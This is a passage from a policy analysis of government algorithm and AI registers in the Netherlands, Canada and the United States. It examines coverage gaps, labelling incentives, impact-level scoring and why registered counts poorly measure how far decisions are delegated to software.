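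Dutch courts have created a separate duty to disclose. A public body must reveal the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision promptly, without waiting for a request, and in a form that others can use. It owes this duty to the parties in particular cases, so the duty helps someone contest a decision but does not produce a list of systems.

Verboeket and van den Brink also give the best indication of where automated decisions are concentrated. In a 2018 survey, many Dutch public bodies stressed that a civil servant always reviews or investigates an algorithm's output. Processes with no human involvement were mainly at agencies that issue very large numbers of decisions, such as the tax administration and the student finance agency. A few register entries from these agencies could easily represent more automated decisions than the hundreds of entries from municipalities.

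### A voluntary register with deadlines

No general law required Dutch public bodies to register their algorithms in 2026. Interior ministry officials had studied a statutory duty in 2025 and advised against it because they thought it would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. In September the ministry told parliament that a duty was not yet appropriate. It preferred to turn its guidance on responsible algorithms into a standard that independent auditors could use to check compliance.

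The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had called for compulsory registration two months earlier. It argued that the pioneering phase was over and that most public bodies were still doing too little. More than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5 per cent of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment.

The disagreement is mainly about why bodies fail to register. If they lack staff with the right skills, as several departments told parliament, a legal duty would not provide those staff and might encourage short, defensive entries. If they put registration last because nobody enforces it, a duty would probably help. The defence ministry gave registration a lower priority deliberately. Its state secretary, Tuinman, wrote to parliament that the register was a valuable instrument but that direct work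 on operational effectiveness currently mattered more.

The government has set itself deadlines for registration instead of imposing a duty. Departments promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The latest government position is in a joint letter to parliament from July 2026, Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). The letter announces no general duty to register, but it confirms the end of 2026 as the date for central government to register its risk-selection algorithms. These algorithms choose people or businesses for extra checks, and most count as impactful. Public bodies may leave out details that fraudsters could exploit.

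Parliament asked the government to tell people whenever partly or fully automated risk selection contributed to a decision about them. Central government bodies have agreed to mention such selection in their privacy statements by 31 December 2026. The ministers postponed adding notices to individual decisions until they have the results of research into algorithmic decisions and administrative law. Those notices would also help with measurement, because an agency that had to send them would need to know how many decisions the selection had affected.

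### From 1,034 descriptions to 1,421

The Dutch register is easier to follow over time than most because the dashboard gives monthly totals. The averages in the last column are one total divided by the other.

| Month | Descriptions | Affiliated organisations | Descriptions per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,034 | 471 | 2.20 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 | 491 | 2.66 |
| April 2026 | 1,421 | 507 | 2.80 |
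| June 2026 (to the 5th) | 1,450 | 513 | 2.83 |

Between July 2025 and April 2026 the number of descriptions rose by 387, or 37 per cent. The number of organisations rose by only 8 per cent, so new members can't explain most of the increase. The average organisation had about 28 per cent more descriptions, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Dutch public bodies were using about a quarter more algorithms than nine months earlier.

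The totals do not support that conclusion. The dashboard would look the same whether all 387 descriptions were of systems that started running in those nine months or of systems that had been running for years.

Other evidence suggests that late registration explains much of the rise. The register grew by 81 descriptions in December 2025, when the deadline for high-risk systems fell, more than in any other month of the period. Growth averaged 54 descriptions a month between July and December, then 29 a month over the next four months. Automation is unlikely to have slowed so abruptly at New Year. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) also presents new entries at two publication events a year, which will produce jumps unrelated to when systems came into use.

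In an August 2025 letter to parliament, the economics ministry described a backlog at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which handles business subsidies (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025). A task force there looked for algorithms that were operational up to the end of March, identified 38 and published nine. The nine new register entries were therefore for systems the agency was already running.

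A new entry does not have to involve a decision. The 1,000th came from the Copyright Monitoring Board, which supervises organisations that collect royalties. According to Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025), the board registered an AI pilot to gain experience, and its director said it had not yet integrated AI into its supervision.

Organisations that had joined without publishing anything add to the problem, because the average includes them from the start. In June 2026, roughly 195 of the 342 municipalities on the dashboard had published at least one description, almost 90 had joined but published none, and nearly 60 had not joined. Since more than half had published nothing in July 2025, part of the growth must have come from municipalities publishing for the first time, and few of these are likely to have started using algorithms only that year.

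It would be better to sort entries by the date each system came into use. Some Dutch entries give this date, which some British records lack. The entry for the system that tracks parents harmed by the childcare benefits affair, for example, gives December 2021. But counts for the most recent years would always be too low until public bodies registered their newer systems, and systems retired before the register opened might never appear.

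### One software package, many entries

Municipalities account for about 900 of the 1,450 descriptions. They all perform many of the same tasks and often buy the same software for them. The clearest case is civil-affairs software, which processes matters such as changes of address. Many municipalities have entered the same products separately.

If 60 municipalities use one such package and each describes it, the register contains 60 entries for a single product. If another 40 that have used it for years publish entries later, the total rises by 40 even though no municipality has changed how it makes decisions.

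Whether this is double counting depends on the purpose of the count. A list of distinct systems should include the package once, but a study of how many councils rely on it should count all 100 entries, because each council is responsible for its own decisions. Neither total measures delegation, because neither counts decisions. The number of entries also would not show that one change by the shared supplier could alter decisions in 100 councils at once.

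National bodies can make the total too low by counting several algorithms as one. In a 2025 letter to parliament, the finance ministers Heinen and van Oostenbruggen reported 26 "clustered" impactful algorithms at Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance. They did not say how many algorithms each cluster contained. A count of descriptions could therefore give far more weight to 60 copies of an address-change package than to the software used for the country's allowances.

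### How much of the government's AI the register includes

The best-known estimate of the Algorithm Register's coverage comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The Court asked 70 central government organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, and they reported 433 systems. Only 22 of these, or 5 per cent, were in the register.

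That figure includes systems that nobody was using. Of the 433, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and the status of five was unknown. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register covered 18 per cent of working AI systems in central government in 2024. If some of the 22 were experiments or had ended, it covered less.

When members of parliament asked why only 5 per cent of the systems were registered, the government answered that not all AI systems have to be, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house. This partly justifies the low figure, because about two-thirds of the reported systems had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. They included tools that turn speech into text or remove names from documents. Leaving such systems out does little harm to the register as a measure of delegation.

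The remaining third is more important, comprising 140 systems that the Court identified as having a direct effect, including 82 for inspection and enforcement. One helps select health professionals' re-registration applications for closer review because they are more likely to fall short of the legal requirements. Another, at the employee insurance agency UWV, predicts who may have no income when their unemployment benefit ends, so that staff can offer extra support. Even if all 22 registered systems belonged to this group, the other 118 would have been missing from the register, though some of those were experiments or had ended.

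The organisations surveyed reported on themselves, and the Court did not check whether their answers were correct or complete. It excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI that officials use on their own initiative. One organisation worried that software from a supplier could contain AI without its knowing. These gaps suggest that the true number of systems was higher than 433 and the register's coverage lower. The survey's definition of AI also left out systems with hand-written rules, which make up a large part of the register, so the survey cannot show how well the register covers them.

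After the survey, parliament passed a motion asking every department for a plan to register its impactful algorithms. The replies are more useful for studying individual agencies, because they often include both the number of algorithms an organisation has found and the number it has published. Outsiders lack this information about British departments.

| Organisation | Algorithms identified | Published by mid-2025 | Source |
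|---|---|---|---|
| Dienst Toeslagen (allowances) | 46, of which 26 impactful | 5 | Heinen and van Oostenbruggen |
| Finance ministry, policy department | 19, of which 8 impactful | 10 | Heinen and van Oostenbruggen |
| Competition and consumer regulator | About 50, none impactful | 2 | Ministerie van Economische Zaken |
| Institute for mining damage in Groningen | 6 impactful, others not yet counted | 4 | Ministerie van Economische Zaken |

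Coverage varies from about 4 per cent at the regulator to two-thirds of the impactful algorithms at the mining damage institute. The social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) reported that the body that pays state pensions had already published all its known high-risk and impactful algorithms. Multiplying every organisation's entries by the same factor to correct for missing ones would therefore give the wrong total for most organisations.

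Parliament demanded a register because of the childcare benefits affair, yet in 2025 Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays those benefits, had published only five of its 46 algorithms or clusters. Heinen and van Oostenbruggen blamed new developments in the algorithms and a staff shortage. They planned to publish 11 of the impactful algorithms that year and the rest in 2026. Cath and Jansen's warning about what registers leave out applies here, though the backlog looks more like a lack of capacity than an attempt to hide anything.

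These lists change as organisations learn more. The social affairs ministry had expected 25 impactful algorithms at the Inlichtingenbureau, a body that exchanges data for municipalities. A year later the number was 16, partly because one of the bureau's services had ended. A fall like that provides information about automation that the register's rising total would hide.

In September 2025 the interior ministry asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register. An independent test could supply the coverage figures that the organisations' own reports cannot. The ministers' letter of July 2026 mentions no result. The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has rated progress on registration as insufficient twice in a row, most recently in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It observed that registration is barely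 compulsory, if at all, so the public can consult only a selection of algorithms.

### AI systems under the wrong label

Even a complete register would mislead readers if organisations put systems in the wrong categories. When the authority released that report in March 2026, it warned that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

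Some of this is probably honest confusion. The line between a statistical formula and an AI system is hard to draw, and a team that bought its software may not know how it works. But organisations also have a reason to prefer the less demanding label. The Court of Audit had already pointed out that the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems give organisations an incentive to rate their systems as lower risk. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial in its survey, organisations rated 155 as minimal risk and only 30 as high risk, and they had made no risk assessment for a third of the high-risk ones.

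Because so few high-risk systems are registered, labelling errors can greatly distort the count. If one in ten of the 653 algorithms labelled impactful were really a high-risk AI system, the register should list about 106 high-risk systems instead of 41. The count could also jump if the authority persuaded organisations to correct their labels. Readers of the dashboard would then see what looked like a rapid spread of high-risk AI, even if no public body had introduced any that year.

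## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and AI Register

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments have had to comply with it since April 2020. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first answer a questionnaire on the system's risks, publish the results, and adopt safeguards that become stricter as the risks increase. A national register of AI systems, the AI Register, followed in November 2025. Its 409 entries range from border screening tools to chatbots for staff.

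The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the rest of the federal government, is responsible for both the Directive and the AI Register. The Directive is probably more useful for understanding delegation, because its limits on what a system may decide alone depend on what is at stake. A measure of the share of decisions delegated to AI would also need to account for the stakes.

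### Which systems the Directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, defines its main term, "automated decision system", as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". An official who reads a machine-written summary of an application before refusing it is using such a system, although a person makes the decision. The term could therefore mislead anyone who wants to count automated decisions, because the number of systems under the Directive does not show how many decisions are automated and how many are only AI-assisted.

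The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, sets out five conditions that a system must meet:

- One of about 97 federal institutions uses it.
- The institution developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
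- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production, so its output affects real people, even if only in a pilot.

Administrative decisions are mostly operational ones, such as whether to grant a permit or benefit, let someone into the country, hire an applicant for a public service job or investigate a person's conduct. The Directive does not cover policy decisions, but the government invites departments to follow it for systems that support such decisions.

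The condition about judgement applies whatever the technology, so a set of hand-written rules or a regression formula can qualify. But a system that restricts a programme to people aged 18 or over does not qualify if the regulations clearly set that limit. Similarly, according to the guide, the Directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, but not software that sorts them by age and province under rules fixed in law.

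This comes closer than the British or Dutch rules to separating clerical work from discretion, and a delegation measure could borrow it. But the department itself judges whether a legal rule is straightforward, and it can be wrong. A rule that looks like simple arithmetic to its programmers may depend on a contestable reading of the law. If officials classify it as a calculation, the Directive does not require them to publish anything about it.

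The Directive excludes only a few bodies, but one is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes and is exempt because of its founding legislation. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, though the defence department is not. National security systems are exempt too, but the government asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they can without compromising security. A benefits system from 2015 that has had only routine maintenance never needs an assessment, however many claims it handles.

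### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

Departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes into production, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They publish the second version on the government's open data portal.

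The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Each answer to a risk question adds points to the "raw impact score", which has a maximum of 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
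| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The questions about reducing risk have a separate maximum of 75 points. Only a department that scores at least 60 of these points (80 per cent) can deduct 15 per cent from its raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and above 75 per cent is Level IV (very high).

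Suppose a system for deciding on work permits has a raw score of 90, which is 53 per cent of 169 and puts it in Level III. If the department has consulted widely, tested its data and set up a good appeal process, it might reach the 60 points needed to lower the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which would move the system to Level II. Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 can move from Level III to Level II in the same way.

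This is reasonable as risk management, because a well-tested system is less likely to go wrong, but it makes the level a poor measure of stakes. Losing a work permit harms the applicant just as much whether or not the department has kept an audit trail. The questions about data cause a similar problem, because they carry slightly more points than those about effects on people, so a system that uses sensitive personal files could rank above one that makes more consequential decisions with simpler data. An analyst who wanted to weight decisions by their stakes would do better to use only the points for the impact area.

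The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On risk questions, not knowing therefore lowers the score, so a team that bought its software and knows little about how it works could end up with a lower level than a team that understands the same software well.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. A Government of Canada presentation for the review that led to the latest amendments gives 51 questions on risk and 34 on reducing it before the update, so the 2025 update added 21 questions. A system's level could change when its department completes the new version, even if the system itself has not.

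### What each impact level permits

The following requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it circulated before amending the Directive in June 2025.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people apply | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
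| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also reasons for anyone refused or facing regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
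| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 text already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, which is the most important rule for delegation. It required the same number of expert reviewers, but no notice at Level I and no approval at Levels I and II. The October 2025 guidance confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

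If departments follow this rule, automated final decisions should occur only at Levels I and II. A count that treated all decisions equally could then show a very high share of automated decisions in Canada, even though each of those decisions had a fairly modest score. Reporting the share separately for each level would avoid this problem. Combining the levels into one figure would require weights, which the Directive does not supply. Its scoring ranks Level IV as more serious than Level II but does not specify how many Level II decisions should count as much as one at Level IV.

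The rule also allows a great deal of delegation at the higher levels, because the person who makes the final decision may rely on a score, a summary and a recommendation that all came from software. The protection it provides depends partly on how well people review such output, which researchers have tested in experiments.

### What the amendments changed

The Canadian government reviews the Directive regularly and has amended it three times. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the April 2023 amendments widened the scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review. The June 2025 amendments aimed to make systems and their effects more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring.

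The 2024 draft proposed requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system", and to use these records to find and correct problems. This would be especially useful for measuring delegation, because a department that also knew how many recommendations the system had made could calculate how often people overrode it. The draft did not require departments to publish either number.

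The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists the proposed requirement among the protections for people with disabilities, as a way "to document system failures". Staff who see an override as a fault report may record the cases where the software was plainly wrong and leave out those where they simply disagreed with it. Those disagreements are better evidence that officials are still using their own judgement.

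The same review proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. The October 2025 guidance refers to this approval as part of the Directive, and to two subsections on reporting, where the 2023 text had one.

### How a visitor visa application passes through the system

In 2022, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published an assessment of the software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The software separates routine applications from those that need closer attention. For routine applications, it can determine without an officer that the applicant is eligible, which includes having enough money for the trip and being likely to leave afterward. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible, for example on security or criminal grounds, and makes the final decision. For the other applications, officers assess both eligibility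 and admissibility, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

The scope guide classifies a process like this as partial automation, because the system makes one decision in a series and an officer makes the last one. How much the department has delegated depends on which decision an analyst counts. Suppose the software sorts 100,000 applications and finds 40,000 applicants eligible. An analyst who counts findings of eligibility would conclude that 40 per cent are automated, while one who counts visas would conclude that none are, because an officer completed every case.

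The second count better shows what officers have stopped doing. Whether a visitor will go home is often the main judgement in a visa application. For the 40,000 routine applicants, no officer makes that judgement, even though an officer's name is on the decision. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that only required a person to make the final decision, but it might not satisfy the 2024 draft, which says that at Levels III and IV staff must also review the system's decisions for accuracy and appropriateness.

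As with the advance payments for British benefit claimants, the software's automatic decisions all favour the applicant, which greatly reduces the harm an error can do to someone seeking a visa. Using the software still transfers power, because the criteria for a routine case determine who gets an easier route into the country and who has to persuade an officer. Applicants whose cases are not routine may also wait longer, or face an officer who knows the software did not clear them.

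Calculating the real percentages would require the number of applications in each group. The questionnaire has sections on the reasons for automation, the clients, the algorithm, the decision, the effects and the data, but none on the number of decisions. The guidance mentions volume only as a reason to review an assessment more often.

### What went into the AI Register

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the AI Register on 28 November 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports that the register covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions and presents it partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work. Some of the government's AI systems date to 1994.

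Departments did not fill in a new form for it, as British teams do. The register's official description, by the Government of Canada (2025), explains that the Secretariat assembled the entries from existing sources:

- published Algorithmic Impact Assessments
- requests under access to information law
- answers to questions from members of parliament
- descriptions of the government's collections of personal data, called Personal Information Banks
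- the government's inventory of its services.

Departments then validated the information. The government calls the register a "minimum viable product", a basic first version for gathering feedback, and acknowledges that some entries are incomplete.

Each source has its own bias. A system is more likely to appear in an access request or a parliamentary question if a journalist or politician already suspected it existed. The collections of personal data reveal only systems that hold files on people. Combining the sources probably revealed more systems than any one source would have, but it also means that two departments with the same software could have very different numbers of entries because outsiders asked more questions about one of them.

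The register covers systems that are or have been in use. Pilots and early experiments appear only if an institution chose to include them. The register excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants. Excluding virtual assistants leaves a gap similar to the one left by Britain's exclusion of ad hoc use of tools such as Copilot.

The first version of the register contains much less detail than the government had promised. The promise was published as *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register* by the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make public commitments to openness. The register was to include how departments use data, how they trained each model, and what they do about quality, accountability, bias, privacy and security. A second version is due by the end of 2026. The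 commitment does not mention how many decisions a system affects or how officials use its output, though "accountability" could be read broadly to include the officials' role.

A public consultation on improvements to the register ran from January to March 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* lists it as complete. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa stressed during the consultation, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, that the first version was not meant to represent the final product in either form or content. Criticism of what its entries leave out therefore applies to a draft, but it is still useful because any missing information added to the second version has to come from the same departments.

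### The study of all 409 entries

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the complete register, examining both what the entries contained and what they left out. The team first counted the entries by institution, intended users, stage of development, supplier and use of personal data. They then read the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the people who use it. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team settled disagreements through discussion.

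The 42 participating institutions make up about a fifth of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies. This share does not measure how much of the government's AI the register covers, because some of the absent institutions may have no AI to report, and a large department that listed only some of its systems would still count as a participant. Estimating coverage would require an independent survey like the one the Dutch auditors carried out.

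Of the 409 systems, 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent, or about 160, were in production. The total is therefore about two and a half times the number of AI systems in use in the Canadian government.

The study also found that 86.3 per cent of the systems were for government employees. Das and colleagues describe these as internal systems for efficiency, and many of them are, including tools for legal research, translation and writing code. But the figure comes from a field that records who uses the software, not whom it affects. Officials are the users of almost any system that supports their decisions, so AI-assisted decisions about the public should be mostly within the 86 per cent. An analyst who excluded those systems as office software would lose most of what a delegation measure is meant to capture.

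The border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 searches multiple datasets and ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods for officers. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Travellers never use it, but may be searched or questioned because of it. Das and colleagues found that the register contains almost no information on how officers review the flags. If officers can treat a flag as a hint, the agency delegates much less to the system than if they must act on every one.

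Another tool, at the department that runs employment insurance, identifies cases in which recalculating a benefit would make no difference. The wording that Das and colleagues quote from the register entry doesn't make clear whether staff still check those cases. If they do, the tool only helps them plan their work, but if they close the cases without checking, the software has decided that the claimants' payments will stay the same.

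Whether a system uses personal information is only a rough guide to whether it affects individuals, because a transcription tool, for example, can handle such information without influencing any decision. According to the study, 21.4 per cent of the systems use personal information, but another 24.4 per cent have no details of their data practices, so the true share could be anywhere from about 21 to 46 per cent.

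The main conclusion concerns what Das and colleagues call "bureaucratic silences". Entries describe what a system can do and how much time it should save, but rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how staff should respond when its output is uncertain, or how free they are to disagree with it. Some entries state that people make the final decision, including one for a security screening tool that points officers to areas of concern. Das and colleagues argue that such statements assign responsibility to people while hiding how the software has already shaped their choices, for instance by determining which cases they look at first.

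They interpret the omissions as part of how the register defines AI as reliable equipment rather than as a way of making decisions that people might contest. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The fields they list include a system's name, description, users, status, date, capabilities, data, results and developer, but none for human review or discretion. The Secretariat also compiled the entries from documents written for other purposes. Departments would probably have written more about discretion if asked. Whatever the cause, nobody can reliably sort the 409 systems into those that decide and those that advise.

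The study's authors acknowledge its limits. They examined only what the register documents, so they could not observe undocumented systems, informal workarounds or what frontline staff do. Their coding was interpretive, and a different framework could have brought out other features of the same entries. They also did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. These limits affect the findings about discretion much more than the percentages, which mostly come from counting the values in the register's fields.

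Chinook, a tool that IRCC uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, does not appear in the register by name, despite years of public concern about it. IRCC may have left it out, or it may be listed under a different name. Either way, someone whose application went through Chinook could search the register for that name and find nothing.

### Why there are so few published assessments

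A published assessment contains far more about a decision than a register entry, but very few systems have one. Das and colleagues cite a list of 303 automated government tools kept by researchers at Western University in Ontario. Only 4 per cent of those tools, or about 12, had publicly available government assessments. The list is separate from the government's register, but if the same rate applied there, about 16 of the 409 systems would have a published assessment.

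Much of this gap is legitimate. A department does not have to publish an assessment until a system is ready for production, so the 44 per cent still in development do not need a published one yet. Many of the rest, such as translation software, play no part in an administrative decision. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless the department has significantly modified them. The register also includes a Canada Revenue Agency system for detecting fraudulent transactions, but the Directive does not apply to the agency.

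The Directive covers hand-written rules and simple automation if they replace human judgement, while the register is for AI. A rule-based system that decides thousands of permits could therefore have a published assessment but be missing from the register if its department did not regard it as AI. An analyst who used only the register could miss some of the systems with the most direct control over decisions.

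Non-compliance may explain the rest. Das and colleagues see the scarcity of completed assessments as a sign that departments are not doing what the Directive formally requires. They are probably right that some assessments are missing, but the 4 per cent figure cannot show how many, because that depends on how many systems the Directive covers. For example, with 12 published assessments, compliance would be 80 per cent if the Directive applied to 15 systems and 12 per cent if it applied to 100.

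Under the 2024 proposals, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how each system meets the Directive's requirements before putting it into production, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. Even a count of those summaries would show outsiders how many new systems departments consider to be within the rules, which they could compare with the assessments on the open data portal.

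## The United States' yearly inventories of federal AI

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies work, combines them into a single file, which has 3,611 entries for 2025. Each entry describes a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI.

The American inventories are especially useful for measurement because they are updated yearly. British and Dutch bodies add entries whenever they finish them, so their totals mostly follow publication deadlines. American agencies review their whole list at about the same time each year, under one set of instructions, and must mark the uses they have ended. The result is close to a time series, and it would show the growth of federal AI use fairly well if the instructions had not changed repeatedly.

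### Who has to report and what counts as AI

President Trump introduced the inventories in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, OMB issues the detailed instructions. OMB has also issued two memoranda on how agencies may use AI, which determine what agencies must report about their riskiest uses. The Biden administration issued the first in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found much more continuity between the two than the change of president would suggest, although Friedler had contributed to the first and may be inclined to see its influence in the second.

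The latest instructions, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), exempt the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research, and they can withhold a use from the public version on grounds set out in freedom of information law. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, the inventories also do not account for AI brought in through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

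Both memoranda exclude software that only follows rules written by people, but include even simple statistical models. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for instance, lists logistic regression models that score the health risks of veterans in its care. Like the Dutch count of high-risk AI systems, the inventories miss decisions that agencies automate with hand-written rules.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively. An agency confirms once that it uses AI for tasks such as drafting documents, sorting incoming email or summarising long reports, however many offices do so. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. If some of those employees use a chatbot to summarise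 case files before deciding them, the agency should report that use separately when it is "high-impact", but someone must first notice it and classify it as such.

### From 710 uses to 3,611

The count of uses for fiscal year 2022 comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The totals for later years come from Brookings. The agency counts in the table include only agencies that reported at least one use.

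| Inventory | Uses | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GAO's count) | About 1,200 | 20 |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | Some missing |
| 2024, revised version | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

The count of federal AI uses fell by two-fifths between 2022 and 2023, but the government almost certainly did not give up that much AI. GAO's count included planned uses, and agencies were running AI in only about 200 cases. How agencies count research probably also affects the totals. NASA, one of the two agencies with the most uses in 2022, reported only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025.

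The total then tripled between 2023 and the revised inventory for 2024, partly because many agencies were reporting for the first time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by following the same 11 agencies, whose reported uses rose 94 per cent, from 571 to 1,110. Better reporting probably explains some of that rise too, because the 2024 instructions were new to these agencies. At least one change, however, tended to lower the count. Tax officials told GAO that agencies had to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024.

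The 2024 total also depends on which version of the inventory is used. The file OMB released that December omitted the Departments of Transportation and Education, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. OMB's later update brought the total to 2,133, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. That was 376 more than in the December file. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compared the 2025 inventory with the December file and found growth of 105 per cent. Growth from the revised total was 69 per cent.

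Even 69 per cent is too high an estimate of the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's 407 additional uses make up more than a quarter of the rise, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by 51 per cent. The energy department's count more than quadrupled to 340, and the department had attributed an earlier jump to clearer guidance on what counted as research. Without either agency, the total rose by about 40 per cent. Some of this growth is surely real, but no one has separated it from the effects of better reporting.

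Most of the 3,611 uses were not in regular operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private project that tallies OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or purchase, and 314 retired ones, which agencies must list for one more year. The other 338 entries fit none of these groups. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted. This equals the sum of the deployed uses, the pilots and those 338, so it apparently includes entries whose stage is unknown. The deployed uses, together with any pilots that affect real cases, are a better starting point for measuring delegation than any of the headline totals.

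Following individual uses from year to year would separate new systems from newly reported ones. OMB requires an identification number for each use but allows agencies to remove it from their public inventories, and several do. Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries by agency and name, and could link just over 1,000. More than 2,500 of the 2025 entries had no match, and some of those were old uses under new names.

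Five agencies account for more than half of the records. Das and Guha found that the top five supplied 58.2 per cent, with NASA the largest at 14.6 per cent. Brookings puts the top five's share at 52.5 per cent, with the health department first, and the agencies' published totals imply a similar share. NASA's 425 uses would be 14.6 per cent of roughly 2,900 records, so Das and Guha may have calculated the shares from only part of the file. With either estimate, a new reporting policy at one agency can noticeably change the national total. The Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pensions and disability benefits, has only 33 entries.

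In September 2026 an executive order directed agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The change did not affect these totals, because OMB had published the 2025 inventory in April. It could complicate comparisons with the next inventory if researchers search the descriptions for "AI" and miss entries that use the new term.

### What auditors found

GAO's 2023 audit found that only five of the 20 agencies had complete information in their inventories. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses.

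The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The auditors could read both the agency's internal inventory and the public one, and could ask staff about tools listed in neither.

The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 active ones in its internal inventory by June 2025, a more than twelvefold increase. But by August 2022 the agency had already started at least 43 uses that it added to the internal inventory only later. Counting from those 43, the increase was about threefold. The IRS's use of AI still grew a lot, since it began 84 of the 126 uses in the three years to June 2025.

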